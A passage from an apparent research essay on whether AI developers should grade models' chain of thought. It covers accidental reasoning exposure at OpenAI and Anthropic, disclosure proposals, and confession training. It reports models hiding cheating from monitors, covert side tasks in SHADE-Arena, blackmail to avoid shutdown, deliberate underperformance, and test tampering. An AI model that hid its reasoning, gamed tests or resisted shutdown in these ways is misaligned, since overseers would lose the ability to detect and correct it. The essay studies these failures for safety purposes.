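A rare penalty can still strongly affect the attempts it applies to. Under DeepSeek's formula, even a tiny deduction counts heavily if the attempts in the group would otherwise score the same. If OpenAI's method is at all similar, training would strongly discourage each of the rare remarks.

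The size of commercial training runs adds to the uncertainty. Redwood Research guesses that the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader saw the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts, and this changed the grade in 1% of those, 1.5 billion tokens would be affected. That could be more than the training in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive.

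There are reasons to be less worried. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely, though they couldn't explain why. People or monitors reading the training attempts might well have noticed remarks that appeared once in a thousand attempts. A model that had stopped mentioning its goals would probably still write out its plan when it tried to do something damaging, so monitoring its work would remain useful. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had such goals.

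How reassuring this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company added information to its post that answered the reviewer's most important questions, but Redwood Research still judged that the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

### Anthropic's accidents

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a larger exposure in Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5 released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Because of a technical error, the code that calculated rewards could read the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning attempts. Anthropic traced the error to tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the reward came from a preference model, which predicts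 the responses people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 8% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.5%, because the effect also depends on the length of the training run and on whether the reasoning affected the grader's score. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same score regardless of the reasoning, while a preference model's score might change with the reasoning's tone.

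Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but two of its tests offer some evidence. In the first, researchers looked for hidden codes by training one copy of the base model on reasoning from 9,000 math problems and another on a paraphrase of the same reasoning. Paraphrasing would have destroyed most information hidden in the choice of words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the two copies performed about equally well, so the original wording probably didn't contain anything important that a reader would miss. But the researchers caution that a model without hidden codes may still leave out things a monitor needs to know. The test is therefore only a little reassuring, because experiments suggest that penalizing reasoning mostly teaches models to leave things out.

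In the second test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret task alongside its main one without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a "modest but notable" change in the model's ability to control its reasoning. The training error may have contributed, but so may the model's greater general ability. Comparing Mythos Preview with a version trained without the error would help to separate the two effects.

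According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this was the third such incident. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of training samples, mostly near the end of training. Before that, Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because its staff were unsure whether they were supposed to avoid doing so.

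Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could easily have caught the largest error by having someone read exactly what the graders received in 100 random attempts. If 8% of attempts exposed the reasoning, a sample of that size would have more than a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find this way, because the same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of including it. An automatic test could check more attempts by changing only the reasoning in a finished attempt and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks.

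This criticism of the repeated failure is fair, particularly since the earlier error in Opus 4.6 was already a warning to Anthropic. The post's explanation of the cause, that many teams were building training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, is weaker because it is admittedly speculative. According to the post, Anthropic's case for the model's safety didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so the company may be more careful elsewhere. The main worry is about the future, when AI systems may do much of the development work and people will have less time to check it.

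The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Soon afterward, OpenAI disclosed its own accident, which even specialists who follow these companies closely hadn't been able to detect from outside.

### A model whose reasoning nobody graded

GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models, although OpenAI was "fairly confident" that it had put no significant direct grading pressure on the model's reasoning.

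OpenAI found no clear loss in models whose reasoning it had graded by mistake, but a large loss in Astra, whose reasoning it apparently hadn't graded. A developer can therefore follow the norm and still lose much of the benefit it is meant to protect. These results don't show that grading reasoning is harmless, because the accidents affected a small share of training and Astra differs from the earlier models in many other ways.

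Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that something similar has happened at Anthropic. He guesses that Claude models put much less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidents aren't the main cause. Claude models sometimes think aloud in their answers, which graders do read, and they don't seem to distinguish sharply between their answers and their reasoning. That would make feedback spillover more likely. If he is right, the larger problem would remain even if graders never saw the reasoning.

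### A proposal for standard disclosures

If following a rule doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, outsiders need to know how readable it actually is. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that leading developers report on five conditions, all of which must hold for monitoring of the reasoning to be useful:

| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
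|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the reasoning | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning matches the computation | Results of several faithfulness tests, before and after the later stages of training |
| The monitor catches harmful behavior | The share of harmful behavior that gets past it |
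| The reasoning adds something to the actions | How much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning |

The conditions form a chain. If a model does its complex thinking without writing it down, for example, a high legibility score means little.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies' disclosures full on the last item and partial on the other four. The companies use different tests and definitions, so their results are hard to compare. But some disclosures are candid. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative.

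None of the five items would require a developer to reveal that it had graded reasoning. Davies and Bearman included this among 21 possible disclosures they scored for qualities such as informativeness and whether outsiders could verify them. This disclosure received full marks for informativeness, because training pressure on the reasoning is the best-documented cause of concealment. Its total was only 12 out of 25, one of the lowest, because outsiders can't check it and companies guard the details of their training.

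Leaving it out is a mistake, because average scores can miss the kind of rare concealment that Redwood Research worries about. The verification problem also seems partly solvable. Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators to work inside the companies. An evaluator with that access could alter the reasoning in a sample of attempts and check whether the rewards changed, without the company having to publish its training methods.

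The two companies' reports and the criticisms of them suggest what a disclosure about graded reasoning should contain:

- **Extent:** the share of attempts in which a grader could read the reasoning, the kinds of task involved, and the stage of training. Even a small exposure near the end of training may matter.
- **Influence:** what kind of grader it was, and how much reading the reasoning changed its scores. Redwood Research suggests dividing the average change in reward by the standard deviation of the rewards.
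- **Scale:** the total amount of training affected, which the developer could give confidentially to an outside reviewer.
- **Effects:** monitorability before and after, along with counts of rare but serious statements such as mentions of power-seeking goals.
- **Inheritance:** whether later models learned from the affected model's transcripts.
- **Search:** how the developer looked for the problem and how much of its training it checked.

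The last item matters because a company that doesn't look for accidents won't have any to report. OpenAI found its accident only because it built a tool to search for them, and the discovery drew unwelcome attention to the company. Without a common standard, the companies that check most carefully may appear to have the worst records.

Disclosure also doesn't oblige a company to act on what it finds. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI's report on Astra drew much criticism, but that the company released the model anyway.

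## Is there a case for correcting an AI's reasoning anyway?

When only actions are penalized, training can reinforce bad reasoning. In attempt D, the agent planned to alter the tests but found the file locked, and training reinforced its plan as strongly as honest work. A model trained this way might behave well on every task its developer built but carry bad habits of thought into new ones. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who calls generalization the "fundamental challenge" of alignment because smarter machines face situations increasingly unlike their training.

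A developer who wants to correct the reasoning has at least four methods, which carry different risks:

| Method | What the developer does | Can the model gain by hiding a bad plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalizing flagged thoughts | Lowers the reward when a monitor objects to the reasoning | Yes |
| Rewarding correct steps | Raises the reward for each step that a grader judges sound | Yes, if it can cheat while writing steps that look sound |
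| Training on examples | Has the model imitate selected pieces of good reasoning | Not directly, but it may learn only the style |
| Teaching principles | Trains the model on documents about how it should act and why | No, because nobody grades its reasoning |

### The argument for training against monitors

The forum essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively defends some training of this kind, including penalties in some circumstances. It points out that developers already train models on proxies (measurable substitutes for the behavior they want), such as unit tests or a judge that scores answers for harmlessness. The essay quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason why developers may train on a model's behavior but not on its internal workings. He thinks whether they should do so depends on facts nobody has established yet. Some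 goals, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched, may even be easier to specify in terms of those internal workings.

The author also thinks today's models are fairly well aligned, partly because of training on proxies. If so, most models that a monitor corrects aren't determined to evade it.

Some experiments support this optimism. In one, Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant hidden weaknesses in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler weaknesses. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the code was harmless. When the researchers trained against both monitors at once, the model could no longer use its reasoning to succeed without giving itself away.

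The research group FAR trained models against a lie detector that reads activations. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with reinforcement learning evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a more accurate detector, or a stronger penalty for drifting from an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. This is encouraging, but a detector that reads activations may be harder to evade than one that reads text the model can reword.

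OpenAI's experiment, in which a penalized model learned to hide its cheating, may also be a poor guide to the effects of better monitors. Josh Levy, who commented on the work, argued that hiding was the easiest thing for the model to learn because the monitor saw only its reasoning. If the monitor had also seen the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both the reasoning and the code.

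Another argument is that readable reasoning matters less as other safeguards improve. The short comment *Should you train against the monitor?* gives a "35% yes" if a developer can deploy only one model. The answer depends on how much safety comes from the model's good behavior and how much from people's ability to monitor it. Training against the monitor loses no safety if monitoring contributes none. The comment predicts that good behavior will matter more over time and favors starting such training gradually.

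### The objections

The main objection is that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts, but also some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in 2022. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training with such detectors "The Most Forbidden Technique." He would train a model only on its output, never on evidence of how it produced that output.

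John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects even to training against bad outputs, because this also rewards bad behavior that looks good. His position is consistent, but it would rule out much of current alignment training. He would prefer to write a goal directly into the network, which would require understanding networks far better than anyone does today.

Steven Byrnes raises a problem for any judge that stays fixed while a model keeps learning. If training pushes hard, the model will probably find ways to fool the judge. If it pushes gently, other training may eventually change the model so much that the judge's corrections can't bring it back. The essay's author replies that regular correction by several different judges could keep the model from drifting that far. This is mostly a hope, because nobody has tested it over the kind of open-ended learning Byrnes has in mind.

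Bronson Schoen worries that companies will treat a useful technique as safe until someone proves that it causes concealment. He thinks they should have to show that it doesn't. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic make this worry more credible, because both companies graded the reasoning even though they meant to avoid it.

### One hundred possible models

A made-up example illustrates each side's worry. Suppose a training process could produce any of 100 models with equal probability. Of these, 60 behave well, 30 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave covertly. Training against a monitor rules out 27 of the 30 open misbehavers and one of the 10 covert ones.

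| | Behave well | Misbehave openly | Misbehave covertly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| After training against it | 60 | 3 | 9 | 72 |

The chance of getting a misbehaving model falls from 40% to about 17%, but the share of misbehaving models that are covert rises from 25% to 75%. The chance of getting a covert misbehaver rises from 10% to 12.5%, because nine of the ten covert misbehavers are still possible while the total number of possible models has shrunk.

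Training lowers the chance of open misbehavior by about 26 percentage points and raises the chance of covert misbehavior by 2.5, so it reduces expected harm unless covert misbehavior is more than about ten times as harmful as open misbehavior. The ratio is probably lower for careless work or exaggerated progress reports, but it could be far higher for a model that is trying to escape human control, because people can stop an open attempt.

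The essay's author makes a similar distinction and is keener to train away sloppy work and reward hacking than scheming. The author thinks a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it at all. One commenter replies that training for such everyday purposes is the problem, because it can also remove the evidence that would reveal scheming, even if the monitor targets only minor faults.

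The example also assumes that training never turns an open misbehaver into a covert one, but this happened in OpenAI's experiment. Suppose that ten of the 27 open misbehavers learn to hide instead of dropping out. There are then 60 good models, three open misbehavers and 19 covert ones. The chance of misbehavior still falls, to about 27%, but the penalty is now worthwhile only if covert misbehavior is less than twice as harmful as open misbehavior. The argument for penalties depends heavily on how often training turns open misbehavers into covert ones, and developers rarely know this.

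Developers can avoid the conversion by using the monitor only as a final check. If it would flag the same 28 models, a developer who discards any flagged model and trains another ends up with one of the same 72. Matt MacDermott makes this point with a harsher example, in which 90% of training methods produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model trained against the test can easily learn to get around it. If the developer penalizes models for failing during training, only about 10% of the resulting models are aligned, as before, whereas if the developer discards the models that fail, about half of those that remain are aligned.

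The drawback is that training a leading model is very expensive, and the developer in the 100-model example would discard 28% of training runs. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until a model passes is also selecting for models that fool the test, though less directly.

### Keeping a second monitor out of training

After the developer trains against the monitor, it flags none of the 72 remaining models, so its results no longer help the developer tell good models from bad ones. A held-out monitor, which the developer never uses in training, can still help with this.

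Suppose a second monitor would flag six of the 12 remaining misbehavers and, by mistake, three of the 60 good models. If it flags the finished model, the chance that the model misbehaves rises from 17% to 67%, and the developer should investigate. If it doesn't, the chance falls to under 10%. Training against the second monitor as well might remove a few more bad models, but the developer would then have no independent way to check whether it had worked.

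The second monitor helps only if it catches models that the first misses. The same AI judge with a new prompt would probably miss many of the same models. Nanda's example is a probe of the network's activations. If developers train against one fixed probe, they can probably build a new one afterward that still works. If they keep rebuilding the probe during training, the penalty may work better, but they may end up with a model that no probe works on.

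Schoen suggests checking an earlier stage of the process that produces the behavior. A developer who trains on actions can check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can check the network's internal activity, but one who trains on internal activity has no earlier stage to check. Nanda replies that there are many ways to examine a network, and that making one unreliable doesn't necessarily make the others unreliable.

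Another commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sees no deep principle against training on reasoning, but wants at least one good test kept out of training and thinks reasoning is the best candidate. That seems right for now. People can read reasoning without special tools, and have already caught a lot of cheating that way. Grading actions in training also gives up a test, but a less informative one.

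### Rewarding correct steps

Researchers once hoped that grading reasoning would make models both safer and more accurate. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared rewarding correct answers with giving feedback on each step. The two approaches produced similar rates of wrong answers on grade-school problems, but feedback on steps was better at preventing correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning. Their share of all correct answers fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

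OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues, used harder competition problems. People labeled about 800,000 solution steps as right, wrong or neutral, and the researchers trained a grader on the labels. A model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the grader picked one. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers. OpenAI argued that feedback on steps could also make models safer by teaching them to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiment didn't test this, since the researchers used the grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

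DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing R1, but abandoned the approach. It found that steps are hard to define outside mathematics and that software often can't tell whether they are correct. Using another model as the judge encouraged reward hacking. Checking only the final answer, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero, avoided these problems and took fewer resources.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed the "mind and face" method, thinks grading steps alone would probably be safe but would produce weaker models, because they would mostly learn to imitate a teacher. Rewarding results alone leads to cheating, but the cheating is visible in the reasoning. He advises against mixing the two.

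Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a more precise rule, which appears to be the framework that the company's safety team has described. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning, and ask how the two are related:

- If the parts are **in conflict**, training makes the reasoning less monitorable. A penalty for planning to cheat conflicts with a reward that cheating can earn.
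- If they are **orthogonal**, meaning that neither helps nor hinders the other, monitorability should stay about the same. A preference for clear writing may often fit here.
- If they are **aligned**, monitorability should improve. In mathematics, a correct step usually helps the model reach the correct answer.

This explains why the early results in mathematics were a poor guide to what happens with cheating. The same penalty can also fall into different categories on different tasks. For example, a penalty for planning to cheat does not conflict with the reward if every way of cheating fails, but then the developer hardly needs the penalty.

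### Training on examples of good reasoning

In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", one copy of a model receives the relevant safety rules and reasons about them before answering. Developers then train another copy to imitate that reasoning and those answers without receiving the rules. A later stage uses reinforcement learning, but in the original version the judge scored answers without access to the reasoning.

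The essay describes this as relatively safe, because imitating the examples gives the model little opportunity to discover a hidden way of thinking. Schoen objects that OpenAI adopted the method without measuring whether it led models to hide their reasoning. A commenter who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reported that they produced far fewer strings of odd, repeated words in their reasoning. This suggests that safety training may have made o3's reasoning harder to read, although the commenter doesn't claim to have shown that imitation was the cause.

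### Teaching Claude why

The best evidence for teaching reasons comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers looked for training that would prevent this and also improve behavior elsewhere. They mainly measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three invented scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

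| Additional training | Amount of text | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these explained examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

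The model in the second row saw about 10,000 examples of good behavior in situations much like the test, yet improved only a little. Adding the reasons for that behavior helped much more.

The advice examples in the last row are less like the test, because the person faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it. Yet they matched the results of 28 times as much text about temptations, and gave the best overall result on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehavior was 19%.

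"Reasoning" in these examples means the explanation that a user sees. The researchers had switched off the separate chain of thought, so the study suggests that developers can improve a model's reasons without grading its chain of thought. The study is not evidence that grading the chain of thought is safe.

In a sample from the blackmail test, the trained model lists five options. The first is blackmail, which it rejects as manipulative before deciding to accept the shutdown. This reasoning follows the same pattern as attempt A, and a monitor that penalized every mention of blackmail would have penalized the sample.

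Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles through documents. Before training a model on conversations, they trained it on invented articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs. A large set of these documents reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't designed to address blackmail. The documents taught the constitution's contents better than the same information in question-and-answer form. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

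Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical training on examples and adopt different values, depending on which document explaining their principles they were trained on first. This supports the idea that examples of good behavior are ambiguous and that an explanation helps a model generalize from them as intended.

### How far the lessons carry

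These methods have not solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that theirs would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic had used the techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, presumably including the later models that broke into outside computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed those break-ins partly on the models' alignment and partly on poor security.

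Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Some contrary evidence comes from failures that researchers can measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in longer behavioral tests, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

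These findings are compatible because the successes concern known faults with good tests, while Lindsey was describing attempts to shape a model's character as a whole. Kutasov and colleagues found both results in one study. Training directly on temptations improved results on the matching test but not on separate audits. A developer who had used those audits in training couldn't have discovered this.

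### Moral education

Parents and teachers face a similar choice. A child who is punished for confessing to wanting to steal a toy learns to keep quiet. Most parents would rather talk about how the owner would feel, tell a story, or ask what the child would say to a friend who was tempted. They are trying to change the child's reasons without discouraging confession. The advice examples and stories in *Teaching Claude Why* do something similar for a model, although training changes the network directly rather than through persuasion.

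*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* uses an analogy with parents to question the need for a held-out monitor. Parents don't usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just so that they can test her there later. The paper admits that the analogy is imperfect, and I see a further weakness in it. Parents also hear from teachers, neighbors and other children, who see how the child behaves when her parents aren't there. A developer has to arrange for such independent evidence deliberately.

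### Depending less on readable reasoning

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, questions how much there is to protect in a model's readable reasoning. After a workshop on monitoring in July 2026, he argued that developers should plan for a future in which the chain of thought isn't useful for safety. Models write out their reasoning because it helps them solve hard problems, and it is lucky that people can read it. If greater capability and readable reasoning come into conflict, he expects capability to take priority. Even now, the network does a lot of computation that never appears in the text. He would therefore put more effort into tools that examine a model's internal states.

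If those tools worked well, the case for training on reasoning would be stronger, because a developer could train on the text and keep the internal evidence for checking. But Potts also gives a reason not to penalize bad thoughts. An agent that doesn't understand wrongdoing is easy to recruit for it. In the film *Robot & Frank*, for example, a robot's owner can enlist it in burglaries because it doesn't know the law. A model also needs to think through harmful possibilities to recognize what a user is trying to do, or to find a security flaw before an attacker does.

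Existing tools aren't ready to replace written reasoning. Potts doubts that they will be enough, and Lindsey wrote that those that translate a model's internal activity into text aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, though Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore lose much of its value before anything can replace it, and training against it now could hasten that loss.

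## How can an overseer act on what it reads without teaching concealment?

An overseer who doesn't penalize reasoning still has to respond when the reasoning reveals cheating, and some responses encourage the model to reveal less next time. Law enforcement has the same problem, because offenders control much of the evidence against them.

### Penalties that pay for cover-ups

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that because catching offenders is expensive, a state should catch few of them and fine those few heavily. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest possible fine isn't always best when offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught.

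Suppose the police catch 20% of offenders, and an offender can spend $10 on hiding to cut his chance of being caught to 10%. If the fine is $50, hiding cuts his expected fine by only $5, so he doesn't hide. If the fine is $200, hiding cuts it by $20, so he does. Quadrupling the fine therefore raises his expected cost from $10 to $30 rather than $40, and $10 of that $30 is spent on hiding, which benefits nobody else.

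The legal scholar Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, thinks this kind of waste is substantial. One example is the money companies spend on policies about which documents to keep. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress broadened the crime of obstructing justice, and the federal sentencing commission effectively doubled the sentence for serious obstruction. Sanchirico argues that penalties for covering up have the same flaw as other penalties. They discourage people from shredding documents, but they give anyone who still does it more reason to hide it. He would rather design investigations that make hiding difficult, for example by questioning accomplices separately, which exploits both the limits of people's minds and the fragility of their agreements to lie.

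Some kinds of hiding also can't be penalized. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives the example of never creating incriminating evidence, and finds that deterring other kinds of hiding doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of hiding. A developer can penalize an agent for deleting a log, which is an action, but can't identify and penalize a sentence that the agent never wrote.

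### When watching makes an agent less informative

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) found that an employer can be better off knowing less about what an employee does when the employee is an expert who wants to look competent.

In his numerical example, an adviser tells a client each month whether to sell her shares. The market crashes in half of all months. A good adviser always recognizes a coming crash but can only guess in calm months, and a bad adviser always guesses. Neither the client nor the adviser knows which kind he is, and both think the two kinds are equally likely.

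If the client sees only whether the advice was right, the adviser does best by following his own judgment, and he is right five-eighths of the time. But suppose she also sees the advice itself, and expects him to follow his judgment. If the market crashes, her estimate of the probability that he is good rises to two-thirds if he said "sell" and falls to zero if he said "hold". If the month is calm, her estimate stays at one-half whatever he advised. He therefore has a reason to say "sell" even when he expects calm. He ends up giving the same advice every month, so he is right only half the time and she learns nothing about his ability.

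Watching can sometimes help the client. If a good adviser could also recognize at least three-quarters of calm months, he would follow his judgment even when she saw his advice, and she would learn more about him by seeing it.

A model in training has no reputation to protect, so reading its reasoning changes nothing unless someone acts on it. But if a grader rewards reasoning that resembles what a good model would write, the model is rewarded for writing it regardless of what it then does. Prat also noticed a problem of self-control, since the client gains most from looking at the advice afterward in exactly the cases where she should have promised not to look. A developer faces a similar temptation at the end of an expensive training run, which is a good reason to decide beforehand how it will use the reasoning.

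### Fines for people who report themselves

Drivers report accidents to the police, and companies report chemical spills, partly because the law treats them more harshly if they don't. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount for reporting should be. An offender reports himself if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

where *r* is the fine for people who report themselves, *p* is the chance of catching someone who doesn't, and *s* is the full fine. If the authority catches 20% of offenders and fines them 100, an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay 20. A fine of 19 for those who come forward is cheaper, so he reports. Deterrence hardly weakens, because the only new offenders are people who would gain between 19 and 20 from the offense.

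The authority also saves money. Suppose 300 people out of 1,000 offend and examining someone costs 5. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 200 people, at a cost of 1,000. With self-reporting, it needs to examine only 20% of the 700 who reported nothing, or 140 people, at a cost of 700.

The scheme still depends on catching people who stay silent. If the chance of getting caught fell to 10%, an offender who stayed silent would expect to pay 10, and nobody would pay 19 to confess. Hiding the offense also makes silence cheaper. An offender who could spend 4 to cut his chance of getting caught from 20% to 5% would expect to pay 9 in total, so the authority would have to lower the fine for reporting to 9 or lose the reports.

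A developer could reward an agent for admitting that it cheated. Suppose an agent earns 1 when its code passes the tests, even if it altered them, but a check catches 20% of these cheats and removes their reward. Silent cheating then earns 0.80 on average. If the developer gave 0.81 to any agent that admitted the alteration in its final report, training would favor admitting it. But if honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, it earns 0.20 on average, so the agent would keep cheating and say so. The reports would mainly help the developer see what to fix.

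### Immunity

Sometimes the law goes further and bars any use of a person's own words against him. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government can force a witness to testify if it gives up using the testimony, and any evidence derived from it, against the witness. Prosecutors may still charge the witness, but they have to show that their evidence came from somewhere else.

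American pilots have a more limited protection. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA, which does not punish pilots. Its analysts may phone him with questions, but they remove identifying details before adding the report to their database. If he files within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

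Denmark's experience suggests that such protection can work. In 2001, it passed a law that made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them. Air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports in the previous year, and filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Errors can't have become that much more common, so controllers must have been reporting a larger share of them. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

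### Reading the reasoning to repair the task

The simplest equivalent for an AI developer is to read the reasoning, keep it out of the reward, and use it to find faults in the task. If the reasoning shows that an agent passes by altering the tests, the developer can restore the original test file before scoring each attempt. An agent that altered the tests and left the bug in place then earns 0, whether or not it wrote down its plan. Honest work earns 0.20, so training now favors it.

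The repair uses evidence derived from the model's own words, which *Kastigar* would forbid a prosecutor to do to a witness. A witness who expected this would stay silent. Training doesn't have this problem within a single run, because the software has already scored the candid attempts by the time the developer reads them, and the repair hurts silent attempts just as much as candid ones. But a model that understood how its developers respond to its reasoning might behave more like the witness.

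### OpenAI's confessions

A repair requires somebody to notice the cheat. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make the model point it out. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, when a system message asks for one. The confession lists the instructions that the model's answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything ambiguous. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone. In simplified form, using *g* as before for the change that makes a piece of text more likely:

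update = task reward × (*g*<sub>reasoning</sub> + *g*<sub>output</sub>) + honesty reward × *g*<sub>confession</sub>

The confession doesn't affect the task reward, so a model that cheats successfully keeps its reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in.

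Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations it failed to confess must be higher, because 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. For example, if it broke instructions in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

The researchers say the model is honest because confessing is easier than lying well. On a coding problem where honest work has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, training favors the hack. A false confession might also fool its own grader half the time, but a true one can point to the exact line of code that cheats, which is easy to check. If that grader accepts true confessions more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

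OpenAI tested this idea with a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The grader became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same grader scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

This is encouraging, but word counts are easy to check once someone points out the mistake. For a subtle cheat, a false denial might get past the grader 99% of the time, while the grader might understand a true explanation only 90% of the time. The denial would then earn more reward than the explanation. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, self-reporting works only if those who stay silent have a real chance of being caught.

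Confessions also seem better at revealing what a model did than why. In a follow-up with improved training, the model became more likely on most tests to admit that it had broken an instruction. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the failures on that test, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay under the limit, which an overseer would need to know to grade a penalty by intent.

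Most of the other missed violations came from real confusion. An agent that thinks it is allowed to alter the tests, like the one in attempt C, doesn't know it has a violation to confess.

Confessions can't yet replace written reasoning. A monitor did worse with confessions than with chains of thought on many of the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of those tests ask whether a hint influenced the model, which isn't misconduct. More fundamentally, a confession covers what the developer thought to ask about, so it can miss an unforeseen cheat that the reasoning would reveal. But confessions worked even when the model answered without writing any reasoning. They also don't require labels showing which answers cheated, so a developer could train a model to confess on every task. OpenAI's experiments were small, and it is unknown whether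 the honesty would last through a full-scale training run.

### Rewarding reasoning that informs

Anwar and colleagues tested a bonus for informative reasoning. The bonus puts pressure on the chain of thought, but it rewards the model for revealing more. It is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Call the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O, and the fact the overseer cares about, such as whether the output cheats, Y. The researchers prove that reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can improve a monitor's accuracy by at most

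√(2 × I(Y;Z|X))

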